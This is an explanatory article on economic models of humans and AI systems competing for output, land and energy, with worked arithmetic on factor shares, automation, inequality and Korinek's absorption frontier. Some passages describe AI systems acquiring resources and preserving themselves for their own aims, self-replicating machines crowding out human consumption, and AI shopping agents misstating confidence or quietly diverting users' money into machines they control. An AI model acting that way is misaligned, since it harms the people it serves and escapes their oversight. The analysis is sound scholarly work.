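# Economic models of resource competition between humans and artificial agents

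## How standard economic models decide who consumes

Economic models of resource competition between humans and artificial agents describe how an economy would divide its output, land and energy if machines took a share for their own upkeep, growth or aims. They form a small branch of the economics of artificial intelligence (AI). Economists have largely studied how firms adopt AI and how it affects jobs and growth, as Hadfield and Koh observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). Most of this work treats AI as a tool whose owner receives the proceeds. Models of competition start from the possibility that this arrangement fails because AI systems come to own wealth, direct spending, or multiply in ways that use up what people would otherwise have had.

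Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a growing population presses against a limited supply of land. Several newer models add machines that compete with people for limited resources. Otherwise, the newer models are mostly standard macroeconomic models with a few equations changed.

### Production and what each input earns

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make from given inputs, which economists call factors of production. The usual factors are labour, capital (machines, buildings, software) and land. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a study of how governments could tax an economy that AI dominates, start from the most common formula, the Cobb-Douglas function:

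Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K the stock of capital, L the amount of work, A the level of technology, and α a number between 0 and 1. If K and L both double, output doubles. If only L doubles, output rises by less, because each worker has fewer machines.

The marginal product of a factor is the extra output from one more unit of it, and in a competitive market each unit earns its marginal product. If one more worker would add 1.2 units of output and the going wage is 1, firms gain by hiring and bid the wage up until it reaches 1.2. For the Cobb-Douglas function, the wage is w = (1−α)Y/L and the return on a unit of capital is r = αY/K. Labour as a whole therefore earns (1−α)Y and capital earns αY, which add up to Y.

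That sum follows from a general result, Euler's theorem, which Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) use in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. Whenever doubling all inputs doubles output, paying each factor its marginal product uses up the output exactly. The owners of the factors therefore have a claim on everything the economy makes, which is why the later arguments depend so much on ownership.

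A fixed factor is an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land in the middle of a city. Machines are not fixed, because firms can build more of them. The income from owning a fixed factor is rent, which means income beyond what is needed to bring the factor into use. Korinek and Lockwood contrast rent with the normal return to capital, the return an investor needs before making an investment. Besides land, their candidates for fixed factors in an AI economy include radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate. They add that the distinction is not always clear, since investment in prospecting may uncover more rare earths.

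### Following 100 units of output

An imaginary small economy has 50 workers (L), 150 machines (K) and 10 plots of land (T). Its production function is Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.6 · T^0.1, with A set so that yearly output (Y) is 100 units. Each unit can be either a basket of consumer goods or a new machine.

| Factor | Quantity | Earnings per unit | Total | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 50 workers | 1.2 | 60 | Workers, as wages |
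| Machines | 150 | 0.2 | 30 | Owners of the machines |
| Land | 10 plots | 1.0 | 10 | Landowners, as rent |

The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to human work, is 60 per cent. Machines wear out, and if a tenth of them fail each year, their owners must spend 15 of their 30 units on replacements and can keep 15 as profit. That leaves people with 85 units of income: 60 in wages, 15 in profit, 10 in rent. Suppose workers spend all of their wages on consumption, while the owners of machines and land consume 20 of their 25 units and put 5 into additional machines. The year's output has then gone three ways:

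100 = 80 (consumption) + 15 (replacing machines) + 5 (new machines)

Firms have sold 100 units of output and paid 100 units of income to the owners of the factors, who spent that income buying the output. Economists call this loop the circular flow of income. The loop starts again next year with 155 machines.

It also shows how the owners of a fixed factor gain when other inputs increase. If the number of workers doubles to 100 while machines and land stay the same, output rises only to about 152. The wage falls from 1.2 to about 0.9, and the rent on each plot rises from 1 to about 1.5 without any effort by the landowners.

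The 100 units exclude intermediate goods, such as the 30 units of electricity and spare parts that firms may have sold one another and used up within the year. Counting these would count the same thing twice, since the price of a loaf already covers the electricity for the oven. Final goods are bought for the buyer's own use and are not used up in making something else for sale. National accountants count both consumption goods and investment goods, such as machines, as final.

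The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, limits final consumption to goods and services that meet the needs or wants of households or the community. Goods and services that producers use up within the accounting period are intermediate consumption, and equipment they use for more than a year is investment. A worker's dinner is therefore final consumption, while the electricity that runs a machine is intermediate consumption. Schooling is final consumption even though it makes the student more productive, whereas a major improvement to a machine is investment. The cases in each pair are physically much alike, but the accounts treat them differently because the worker and the student are people.

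Corporations other than the central bank have no final consumption, according to the United Nations' *Use of income accounts*, a later chapter of the same standard. If a company buys food or electricity, accountants record either an intermediate purchase or pay in kind for its staff. A company that spent all its revenue on running and enlarging its data centres would appear in the accounts as a producer, a saver and an investor, but not as a consumer.

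### Where the model has room only for people

The same convention runs through the mathematics, in three places.

Market clearing, the condition that all output must go somewhere, is one of them. Each person in Korinek and Lockwood's baseline model has a budget. Leave out taxes and government, and it reads:

consumption + next year's capital = wages + (1 + r − δ) × this year's capital

where δ is the fraction of capital that wears out in a year. Adding up these budgets over the whole population, and using the fact that factor payments exhaust output, gives

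C + I = Y

with C for total consumption and I for investment, replacements included. C is a sum over people. Machines do take output, through I, but a machine has no budget of its own and chooses nothing; it receives what its owner decides to spend on it. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, calls this way of modelling "anthropocentric" and sets its two halves side by side. Humans are agents: they take consumption spending, supply labour, and behave according to preferences. Machines are objects, which take investment spending, supply capital services, and behave as the technology dictates. Korinek's neutral word for what both do is absorption, the use of output to maintain, improve or multiply an entity of either kind. It implies nothing about enjoyment.

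Investment, in turn, has value only for the human consumption it later makes possible. People in the model care about their own consumption in every year (and dislike work), and they discount each later year by a factor β, for which 0.96 is a standard value. A person who saves sensibly will satisfy

u′(c today) = β · (1 + r − δ) · u′(c next year)

where u′(c) is the satisfaction from one more unit of consumption. The left side is the cost of giving up a unit now, and the right side is what the extra machine will bring next year, measured again in human satisfaction. No term gives the machine any value in itself. Someone whose consumption is steady will add machines as long as they return more than about 4 per cent a year after wear. In the small economy a machine returns 10 per cent, so people go on saving until there are roughly 250 machines, and there they stop.

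Nothing in the technology makes them stop. Hold the number of workers and plots constant, and suppose the economy simply maintained some larger stock of machines for ever:

| Machines | Output per year | Replacing worn-out machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 250 | 117 | 25 | 92 |
| 400 | 134 | 40 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 177 | 100 | 77 |
| 2,250 | 225 | 225 | 0 |

The economy in the bottom row produces more than twice as much as the one in the top row, and people get none of it. This can't happen in the standard model because people own the factors of production and want to consume. The 2,250 machines would earn only about 68 units a year, less than a third of the annual cost of replacing them. Workers and landowners would have to give up all their wages and rent to cover the difference, which no household would do. This argument would no longer rule out such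 an economy if something other than a household controlled the income, or if machines earned enough to pay for their own replacement and growth.

The last of the three places is the welfare function, the formula economists use to rank outcomes. It adds up people's lifetime satisfaction, sometimes with extra weight on the poor, and gives machines zero weight. Economists can keep this assumption after dropping the other two, because they can expect machines to take a large share of output without thinking that machines deserve any. Later in their paper, Korinek and Lockwood describe an AI entity that owns all the capital and spends part of the output on its own goals, but they still look only for the tax that would be best for people.

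### The Malthusian model

Standard growth models usually take the number of people as given. Malthus made it depend on income. In his model, output comes from land and labour, and land is fixed, so average income falls as the population grows. The subsistence requirement is the income per head at which each adult has exactly one surviving child, as defined in *The economics of early inequality*, which assumes for simplicity that all adults are women who reproduce alone. When income is above this level, the population grows until income falls back to it; when income is below, the population shrinks until income recovers. Suppose income per head is A · √(T/N), with N people on T = 100 plots, technology A = 2, and a subsistence requirement of 1. The population settles at 400. If a better plough raises A to 3, income jumps to 1.5 and families grow until there are 900 people, each with an income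 of 1 again. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this prediction and found that technological gains before industrialisation led to larger but not significantly richer populations. Advanced countries have escaped this pattern over the past two centuries, which Korinek and Stiglitz attribute to the accumulation of capital, technology that made workers more productive, and the choice to have fewer children. They warn that the escape need not be permanent.

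### Which assumptions each position keeps

Standard models assume that only people are final consumers, that investment leads to later human consumption, and that only human welfare counts. Economists who hold that only people consume, and that machines are their property, keep all three assumptions. Those who hold that people and machines both absorb resources give machines their own term in the market-clearing condition and no longer require investment to lead to human consumption. Those who predict that machines will outbid people for land and energy make the same two changes and add a factor in fixed supply, as Malthus did, but still judge the result by what happens to people. Those who think markets can divert output to machines without anyone intending it drop only the assumption about investment. In a model by Ely and Szentes that Hadfield and Koh summarise, machines that copy themselves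 too readily take over all economic activity, and human consumption falls to zero. Others think law and taxes can divide output between people and autonomous AI, meaning AI systems that control resources and spend them on aims no human owner chose. They let such systems own capital and absorb output, but include only people in the welfare function.

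## The view that only people consume and machines are their property

Suppose a company's AI system rents computing power for 40 units and uses it to write software that the company sells for 60. The national accounts record the 40 units as an intermediate purchase and any servers the system buys as investment, regardless of how well the AI chose or whether a person looked at the order. The shareholders own the servers and the 20 units of profit.

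In its simplest form, the standard position is that only people consume and machines are their property. It is supported by the law, which treats software as property, and by the incentives of owners, who pay for a machine's upkeep and growth only while they expect a return. When a data centre and a town bid for the same electricity, the data centre's money comes from its customers and investors, so the townspeople are bidding against other people. On this view, competition between humans and AI is competition between people who own AI and people who don't. People without AI may still lose badly, but their loss is a form of inequality, which economists already know how to model.

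Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, formalizes the same accounting. A delegate, meaning an AI that chooses on a person's behalf, has no budget of its own, and its purchases count against the budget of the person it acts for. Perrier does this to preserve the first welfare theorem, which holds that a competitive market with no missing prices leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. With delegates in the economy, the proof also requires that either the AI's preferences match that person's or someone bears and prices the difference.

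### How machines that replace workers shift income

An AI worker does the work of an employee, but investors can build more of it and collect the income from its work. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call it labour-like in production and capital-like in accumulation. Korinek and Stiglitz describe two ways such a technology creates inequality.

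Innovators can earn a surplus because patents and secrecy let them keep others from using a technology and charge for access, even though any number of people could use it at once. They earn more than their inventions cost when only a few people can innovate. If many can try, competition drives expected profit to zero, but a few still make fortunes while most earn little.

The other is the change in what each factor earns. Take the small economy of 50 workers, 150 machines and 10 plots of land, which makes 100 units a year, and add 50 AI workers, each a perfect substitute for a person. Leaving aside what they cost to build, incomes change like this:

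| Who receives it | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 human workers | 60.0 | 45.5 | −14.5 |
| Owners of the AI workers | 0 | 45.5 | +45.5 |
| Owners of the other machines and land | 40.0 | 60.6 | +20.6 |
| Total | 100.0 | 151.6 | +51.6 |

The wage falls just as it did when the number of human workers doubled. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that each small addition of machine labour lowers the income of the labour already at work by exactly as much as it raises the income of the owners of the other factors. The human workers lose 14.5 of the 20.6 units in the table, and the owners of the AI workers lose the rest, because each new AI worker also lowers the pay of the earlier ones.

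The 20.6 units are a windfall, because the machines and plots already existed and their owners did nothing to earn the gain. A government could tax 14.5 units and give them to the workers without discouraging investment, leaving everyone at least as well off as before. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that this would be difficult in practice, because the tax office would have to tell old machines from new ones.

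Whether everyone can gain depends on how well markets work and on what redistribution costs. Korinek and Stiglitz begin with an ideal case in which people can insure themselves before anyone knows who will be a worker and who an innovator. Workers would buy insurance against falling wages, the winners would pay out, and everyone would welcome the technology. No such insurance exists, partly because nobody can write a contract about something not yet invented. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore regard redistribution as a substitute. The extra output is always enough to compensate the losers if transfers cost nothing. But if transfers waste enough output, no tax can fully compensate the workers, who then have good reason to oppose the technology.

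When markets work badly, an innovation can even hurt everyone. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is farming before the Great Depression, when better methods drove down crop prices. Ruined farmers could not afford to move to the cities and stopped buying what the cities made.

All this shows that compensation is often possible, but not that it will happen. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that innovators will offer it voluntarily. During industrialisation, innovators had a reason to support public schooling because they needed skilled workers. Once machines are smart enough, innovators will no longer have that reason, but they will still have the money to lobby against taxes.

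### When the labour share falls from 60 to 5 per cent

A small labour share does not necessarily mean low wages. In Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest long-run case, investors add ordinary capital in step with AI workers, so the human wage stays the same while human labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

The arithmetic is simple. Total wages are the labour share times output. With a share of 60 per cent and output of 100, workers receive 60. If the share falls to 5 per cent, output must reach 1,200 before they receive 60 again, a twelvefold rise. The last column below gives the tax on owners' income that would bring workers back to 60 at lower levels of output, assuming the tax itself does not reduce output:

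| Output | Wages at 5 per cent | Owners' income | Tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 95 | 58% |
| 200 | 10 | 190 | 26% |
| 500 | 25 | 475 | 7% |
| 1,200 | 60 | 1,140 | 0% |

In the bottom row workers have lost nothing in absolute terms, while owners have gone from 40 units to 1,140. At 2 per cent growth a year, this twelvefold rise in total income takes about 125 years. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that productivity grows by 30 per cent a year once AI has replaced human labour, and at that rate the rise takes less than ten years. If workers' share fell within a decade and growth stayed near its historical rate, workers would spend more than a century below their old income unless someone made transfers to them. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that wages that still buy as many manufactured goods may also buy less housing,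 because richer people bid up the price of good locations.

### Who ends up owning the machines

If most income comes from machines, its distribution depends on who owns them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect ownership of AI to be more concentrated than ownership of other capital, which is already far more concentrated than the ability to work. Capital is more concentrated because people can accumulate and bequeath it, whereas each person has only one brain. AI also favours a few large companies because it is extremely expensive to train and a firm can copy its software onto any available hardware.

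In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel revive the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Once robots can swing the hammers, they think, accumulating capital will no longer lower its return in this way, and so will no longer limit the concentration of wealth.

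Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone's wealth had the same composition, the income coefficient would rise to 0.75. They expect it to go higher, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, which gains little from automation. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the public shares held by households, and the poorest 50 per cent own 1 per cent. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the income coefficient could settle at around 0.95. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

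Differences in saving and returns would then increase wealth inequality further. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows at 6 per cent a year and the other at 4, the first family will own 87 per cent of their combined wealth after a century. Some of the gap in returns exists because many fast-growing companies stay private and take money only from large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital was 8 per cent in 2000 and has since risen to 19 per cent.

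The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but disputes that it must approach 100 per cent. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, that would require capital to grow without limit, and the return on one more machine would have to stay above what savers demand however many machines already existed. Rapid progress raises the return needed, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, each new machine must earn 33 per cent a year, for ever. Albrecht therefore thinks the share could stop at 70 or 80 per cent. This is a good objection to the claim that the share must approach 100 per cent, but a much weaker answer to the worry about inequality, because a capital share of 80 per cent, with ownership distributed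 as it is now, would still be far outside historical experience.

Workers have also helped pay for investment through their savings. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point after which investors no longer depend on those savings, because saving out of the income of capital and AI workers covers all the investment that further automation requires. Breakaway can come closer even when the latest step in automation slightly lowers output, provided that the step moves enough income from workers to owners who save a larger share of it.

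Maresca studies what people would do now if they saw this coming. In the model, AI takes over all human labour at some uncertain date, and households then receive AI labour according to their wealth on that date. Household i, with capital k_i, receives a share proportional to k_i^λ. The parameter λ sets how far wealth decides control. At λ = 0 everyone gets an equal share, at λ = 1 shares are proportional to wealth, and very high values come close to winner-take-all. For example, if one household in a group of ten owns 10 units and the other nine own 1 each, the rich household's share of the AI labour is:

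| λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rich household | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |

Each household has a reason to save more before the date arrives, to claim a larger share. When all of them do so, none gains a larger share, and they have given up consumption for nothing. Since owning capital now brings a claim on future AI labour as well as its ordinary return, lenders want extra interest to part with it. With λ = 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent with λ = 0. Maresca assumes the values of λ rather than estimating them, and the model holds the total amount of labour constant, which makes the contest zero-sum by construction. The model shows how strongly a belief in wealth-based control could affect saving, but not whether control would follow wealth.

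In all of these models the owners are people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists this among the assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Trammell and Patel argue that the future belongs to whoever saves the most and invests for the longest run, so they expect charitable trusts that spend slowly to hold a growing share of wealth. An AI that owned capital and had no household to support could save nearly all its income. The researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

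Inequality models can describe part of that outcome almost unchanged. Growiec and colleagues include a fraction of AI owned by foreigners, and observe that it makes no difference to the domestic population whether foreigners or autonomous AI receive the income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) models such a country, which pays about an eighth of its output abroad in fees for AI. Ownership drifts until foreigners hold around 70 per cent of its capital. If autonomous AI took the foreigners' place, the country's accounts would look the same, but the world's accounts would change because foreigners' spending counts as human consumption somewhere.

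### AI that buys on a person's behalf

AI that shops for people, which Hadfield and Koh call a proxy consumer, also complicates the standard view. Nobody can specify their wishes for every possible product, so the AI's choices will differ somewhat from what its user wants. At given prices, the user gets a worse basket of goods, much as if they had made the mistake themselves. If many AI shoppers err in the same direction, prices also stop reflecting what people want, and firms make the wrong things. This second problem disappears when each buyer is too small to move prices and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. For example, if 10,000 AI shoppers each misjudge a product's value by about 10 units, independently, their average error is about 0.1, but if they all run on one model that overrates the product by 10, their average error is 10.

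Experiments suggest that mistakes are often shared, because everyone who uses the same model would get the same bias. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that market shares depended on which model was buying, in tests where AI shoppers made 1,000 choices in each product category and the products were reordered each time. In 4,500 runs for *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), five models chose working hours and income for imaginary workers. When told only to serve the worker, the models always picked the highest-scoring option. When the instructions contained conflicting objectives, Claude mostly kept to that option, GLM mostly moved to lower incomes, and GPT-mini and Qwen pushed some low earners towards higher incomes.

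A user can lose even if the AI chooses perfectly. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, found that sellers could infer a buyer's willingness to pay, almost one for one, from how the buyer's AI talked. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which an AI's mistakes can help buyers, because its distorted choices push prices down by more than the mistakes cost. These effects move money between buyers and the sellers' owners, who are also people, so the standard description still fits.

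Perrier shows that the user's loss from the AI's errors is at most twice the largest gap between the AI's valuation of any basket and the user's own. If the gap is never more than 3 units, the user can never lose more than 6. For example, the AI might value a basket worth 20 to the user at 17 and one worth 15 at 18. It would then choose the second basket, and the user would lose 5.

*The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of AI agents that misstate their confidence, measures the user's loss as a share of what an honest agent would have gained for them. If someone gets 80 units of satisfaction from shopping alone and would get 100 with an honest agent, a result of 90 is a loss of 50 per cent. A result of 70 is a loss of 150 per cent, and the person would do better without an agent. Up to a loss of 100 per cent, the AI is an imperfect servant. Above that, the user has a reason to switch it off,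 and whether it is still a servant depends on whether the user notices the loss and is able to stop.

Where misdirected money goes matters at least as much as how much is misdirected. In the small economy, AI shoppers might handle all 80 units of consumption and misdirect 5 per cent of it, or 4 units a year. If that money goes on things nobody wants, people lose 4 units each year, but the annual loss does not grow. If a platform steers the money to its own shareholders, other people consume it. But if the AI shoppers put the 4 units a year into machines that they control, and reinvest the 10 per cent return, they control about 64 units' worth after ten years and about 229 after twenty, in an economy that began with 150 machines. (The return would fall somewhat as the number of machines grew.) The machines would still legally belong to the people whose money bought them, and official statistics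 might still record 80 units of human consumption. A persistent error of 5 per cent is therefore enough to make the description wrong if it accumulates and no person can find it or reclaim the proceeds, while a much larger error that wastes money at random is not.

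## The view that people and machines both absorb resources

If AI agents bought goods and built up machines of their own, the national accounts would still look normal. Korinek has proposed a way to describe an economy that avoids this problem by leaving ownership out of the definitions. An economist using it adds up how much output goes to people and how much to machines before asking who is in charge.

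Korinek starts by imagining a visitor from another galaxy who sees people carrying little black boxes and constantly checking them. The visitor can't easily tell which controls the other, and would probably conclude that two kinds of moderately intelligent entity were living in symbiosis.

Korinek worked on the framework from 2017 to 2019, mostly in lectures. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) set out the main propositions and a simple example economy. Later versions added cases and renamed some concepts. For example, the "Malthusian frontier" of January 2018 was called the "absorption frontier" by September. Korinek's curriculum vitae (2024) still listed the project as a working paper. The slides give the propositions without full proofs, but the algebra of the example is short enough to check by hand.

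### Four properties that people and machines share

An entity, in this framework, is anything with four properties. It absorbs resources, supplies a factor of production, behaves in a way that an economist can describe, and changes in number according to a rule, which economists call a law of motion:

next year's number = G(x) × this year's number

Here x is absorption per head (or per machine) and G is the growth function. The population grows when G(x) is above 1 and shrinks when G(x) is below 1. The subsistence requirement, s, is the absorption at which G(s) = 1. Korinek counts both populations in efficiency units, so a server that does the work of two older ones counts as two.

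For ordinary capital, if a tenth of all machines wear out each year and one unit of output makes one new machine, then G(x) = 0.9 + x, and a machine's subsistence requirement is 0.1 units a year. In the small economy that makes 100 units, the 150 machines absorb 20 units, or 0.133 each. G is therefore 1.033, and there are 155 machines the next year. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) lists standard growth models as special cases of the framework, along with a Malthusian model in which population growth slows once people receive less than subsistence.

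Economists can describe an entity's behaviour without knowing whether it feels anything. A person with 10 units to spend on food and shelter might choose 5 of each because that mixture is the most satisfying. An AI with 10 units to spend on chips and electricity might choose 5 of each because that mixture adds the most computing power. The same formula, such as the square root of the product of the two quantities, can represent satisfaction in the first case and growth in the second, and it predicts the same purchases. This is why Korinek treats maximising utility and maximising growth as equivalent descriptions.

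An AI might have a goal other than growth. Korinek borrows an argument from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any final goal has reason to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these help it achieve that goal. If they are right, an AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips will behave similarly in the market for electricity.

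With people and machines described in the same terms, the market-clearing condition becomes

Xh + Xm = Y

where Xh is everything people absorb, Xm is everything machines absorb, and Y is output. In the small economy, people absorb 80 units and machines 20. These are the same numbers as consumption and investment, and so far Korinek has only relabelled them. The relabelling is still useful, because "investment" implies an investor who expects to consume later, while "machine absorption" implies nothing about why the machines received the output.

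"Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, but the basic economic function is the same. Much of what people absorb also makes them more productive, so the line between consumption and investment is already blurred for them. Korinek's 2019 lecture says that education and health care, which have been among the fastest-growing sectors of recent decades, raise the efficiency units in each human body, much as an upgrade does for a server.

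In the standard model, people's desire for future consumption determines how much they invest. Merging the two categories leaves out this explanation. Korinek's equation would hold whether machines absorbed 5 units or 95, so something else has to explain the split between people and machines.

The framework also changes how economists measure growth. In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018), Korinek calls growth "entity-specific" because people and machines buy different things. Suppose total spending rises by 5 per cent in a year, while the price of what people absorb rises by 2 per cent and the price of what machines absorb falls by 20 per cent. The new total would buy 3 per cent more of what people absorb, or 31 per cent more of what machines absorb. Korinek expects such a gap because what people absorb contains more human labour, which does not get cheaper as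 fast as chips do. Real interest rates are also much higher when measured using the prices of what machines absorb.

### Horses, corporations and enhanced humans

Horses are Korinek's first example of an entity that is neither a person nor a machine. A horse absorbs hay and pasture and supplies pulling power, and owners breed more horses as long as they expect the animals' work to cover the cost of keeping them. Horses and people lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses' farm work nearly worthless. Horses still needed as much food, so owners stopped breeding replacements. Korinek quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance in the same way.

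The comparison with horses is weaker for the many people who own land or shares, or have a claim on a government, because they can keep absorbing resources after their wages fall. Horses had no income except what their work was worth to an owner. A person without such other income would be much closer to the horse's position.

Corporations, governments, churches and charities can also count as entities. They absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves, and they accumulate wealth, while the people who supposedly control them have limited rights over them. A shareholder in a technology company, for instance, can sell the shares but can't easily stop the company from building another data centre. Korinek suspects that superintelligent systems will first develop in AI-driven companies, and that these companies' algorithms will become stakeholders alongside managers and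 owners. The lecture's example is Mark Zuckerberg on one side and Facebook's algorithms on the other.

Korinek (2026) returns to the same theme in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*. Governments, corporations and markets let people cooperate on a huge scale, but have developed "interests of their own". AI has moved from calculating to advising to making decisions within goals that people set, and may later set its own goals. Korinek thinks economists have studied AI as a calculator and adviser at length, but have barely begun to study the later stages.

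Counting corporations is a problem, though, because they consist largely of people and machines, whose absorption overlaps with theirs. If a company pays an engineer who spends the salary on food, the food can't count as both the engineer's absorption and the company's. Korinek's list of possible agents has the same problem, since it includes both bees and bee colonies, and both human organs and whole humans. An economist has to choose one level before adding up absorption. Korinek also offers a second definition of an agent, based on the idea from evolutionary psychology that people attribute a goal to something when doing so helps them predict it. This definition makes the choice less arbitrary, because a corporation is then worth treating as an entity when its spending is easier to predict from the company's growth than from its shareholders' wishes.

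Enhanced humans are the third case. Korinek begins with a rich person who tightly controls a powerful company, and suggests treating the two as a single entity. Genetic engineering or implants might later let rich people buy superior intelligence directly. Each enhanced person would count as a large number of efficiency units and absorb correspondingly more resources. Enhanced and ordinary people would then compete for land and energy, and the same equations would apply.

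### How many people and machines an economy can sustain

Korinek's example economy has one good, which both people and machines absorb. Output is

Y = T^a · (Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−a)

T is the fixed factor, for example land. Lh and Lm are the numbers of people and machines, and Ah and Am are the amounts of work each person and each machine does. People and machines are perfect substitutes, so only their total work matters. The exponent a is the share of output that goes to landowners as rent.

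Populations stay constant when output exactly covers everyone's subsistence requirement:

sh·Lh + sm·Lm = Y

Many combinations of Lh and Lm satisfy this equation. The absorption frontier consists of the efficient ones, where the economy could not sustain more people without fewer machines, or more machines without fewer people.

Consider first an economy without machines. Its population settles where sh·Lh = T^a · (Ah·Lh)^(1−a). Dividing both sides by Ah·Lh gives

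T^a · (Ah·Lh)^(−a) = sh/Ah

Now add one small machine. Its marginal product is (1−a)·Am·T^a·(Ah·Lh)^(−a), and by the line above this equals (1−a)·Am·sh/Ah. The machine absorbs sm. If it produces more than it absorbs, it leaves a surplus that can feed additional people. If it produces less, it takes food from those already there. The largest sustainable human population therefore includes machines only if

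(1−a)·Am/sm > Ah/sh

The ratio Am/sm is a machine's work per unit of upkeep, and Ah/sh is the same for a person. Machines help only if their ratio exceeds a person's by some margin, because each person in the human-only economy lives on the average product, which includes land rent, while an extra machine adds only its marginal product. A machine has to be twice as efficient as a person when a = 0.5, but only 11 per cent more efficient when a = 0.1.

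Let a = 0.5 and T = Ah = sh = sm = 1. Without machines, the economy sustains 1 person, who produces and absorbs 1 unit. With no people, the same land could sustain 1.5 machines with Am = 1.5. But the first such machine added to the human economy would increase output by 0.75 units and absorb 1, leaving 0.25 units less for people. Korinek calls this case competition over resources.

If Am = 4, the first machine adds 2 units and absorbs 1. Adding more machines lowers the marginal product of each, and the gain to people ends when it has fallen to 1:

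0.5 × 4 / √(total work) = 1

Total work is then 4, and output, its square root, is 2. Each person and each machine absorbs 1 unit of output, so Lh + Lm = 2. A person does 1 unit of work and a machine does 4, so Lh + 4·Lm = 4. The solution is 4/3 people and 2/3 of a machine, where the units could be billions. Machines have raised the sustainable human population by a third, and Korinek calls them symbiotic.

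A person's wage at this point is the marginal product of human work, 0.5/√4 = 0.25, which is only a quarter of subsistence. Land rent is half of output, or 1 unit. Divided among 4/3 people, it gives each of them the other 0.75. The same calculation for other levels of machine productivity gives these human maximums:

| Work per machine (Am) | People | Machines | Output | Wage per person | Rent per person |
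|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2.29 | 1.71 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 20 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Better machines let the economy sustain more people but lower the value of each person's work. In the bottom row, people live almost entirely on rent, and anyone who owned no land would earn a twentieth of what they needed.

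Population can exceed these limits for a while. Korinek distinguishes the absorption frontier, which shows the populations that can last, from a static frontier, which shows the populations an economy could have next year given what it produces this year. Suppose Am = 4, each population grows in proportion to what it absorbs, and people take all 2 units of output. Next year there will be 2 people and no machines. Those 2 people produce only 1.41 units, so their number falls to 1.41, then to 1.19, and eventually back to 1.

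Rich countries have escaped this Malthusian pattern, so the frontier measures only what the economy could support, and people might take the gain as a higher standard of living rather than a larger population. If their number stayed at 1 while Am rose to 4, and they owned all the land, the economy would add 0.75 machines and produce 2 units, leaving 1.25 for the one person. The conclusion about wages would be the same, since 0.25 of the 1.25 would come from work.

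### What ownership of land decides

Korinek argues that the owners of the fixed factor determine which point on the frontier a competitive economy will reach. Market clearing and subsistence requirements are not enough to determine it.

At the human maximum, people own all the land, and each machine produces 1 unit at the margin and needs 1 unit of upkeep. Korinek offers two readings. In one, people own the machines, collect 1 unit from each and spend it on upkeep. In the other, the machines own themselves and spend everything they earn on staying in operation, so they are "emancipated but broke". Populations, wages and output are the same in both, so it makes no difference to people whether they own the machines.

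This is surprising after the example in which the owners of 50 AI workers collected 45.5 units a year. That calculation held the number of AI workers constant and left out their cost. Once anyone can build more, competition pushes their earnings down to the cost of keeping them, and the gains go to whoever owns what nobody can build. (Savers who insisted on a 4 per cent return would stop building a little sooner, and machine owners would keep a small profit.)

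Now let machines own part of the land and spend their rent on their own upkeep and growth. With Am = 4, the steady states are:

| Land owned by people | People | Machines | Output | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 56% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 0.17 |
| 29% | 0.58 | 2.92 | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 0% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.0 | – |

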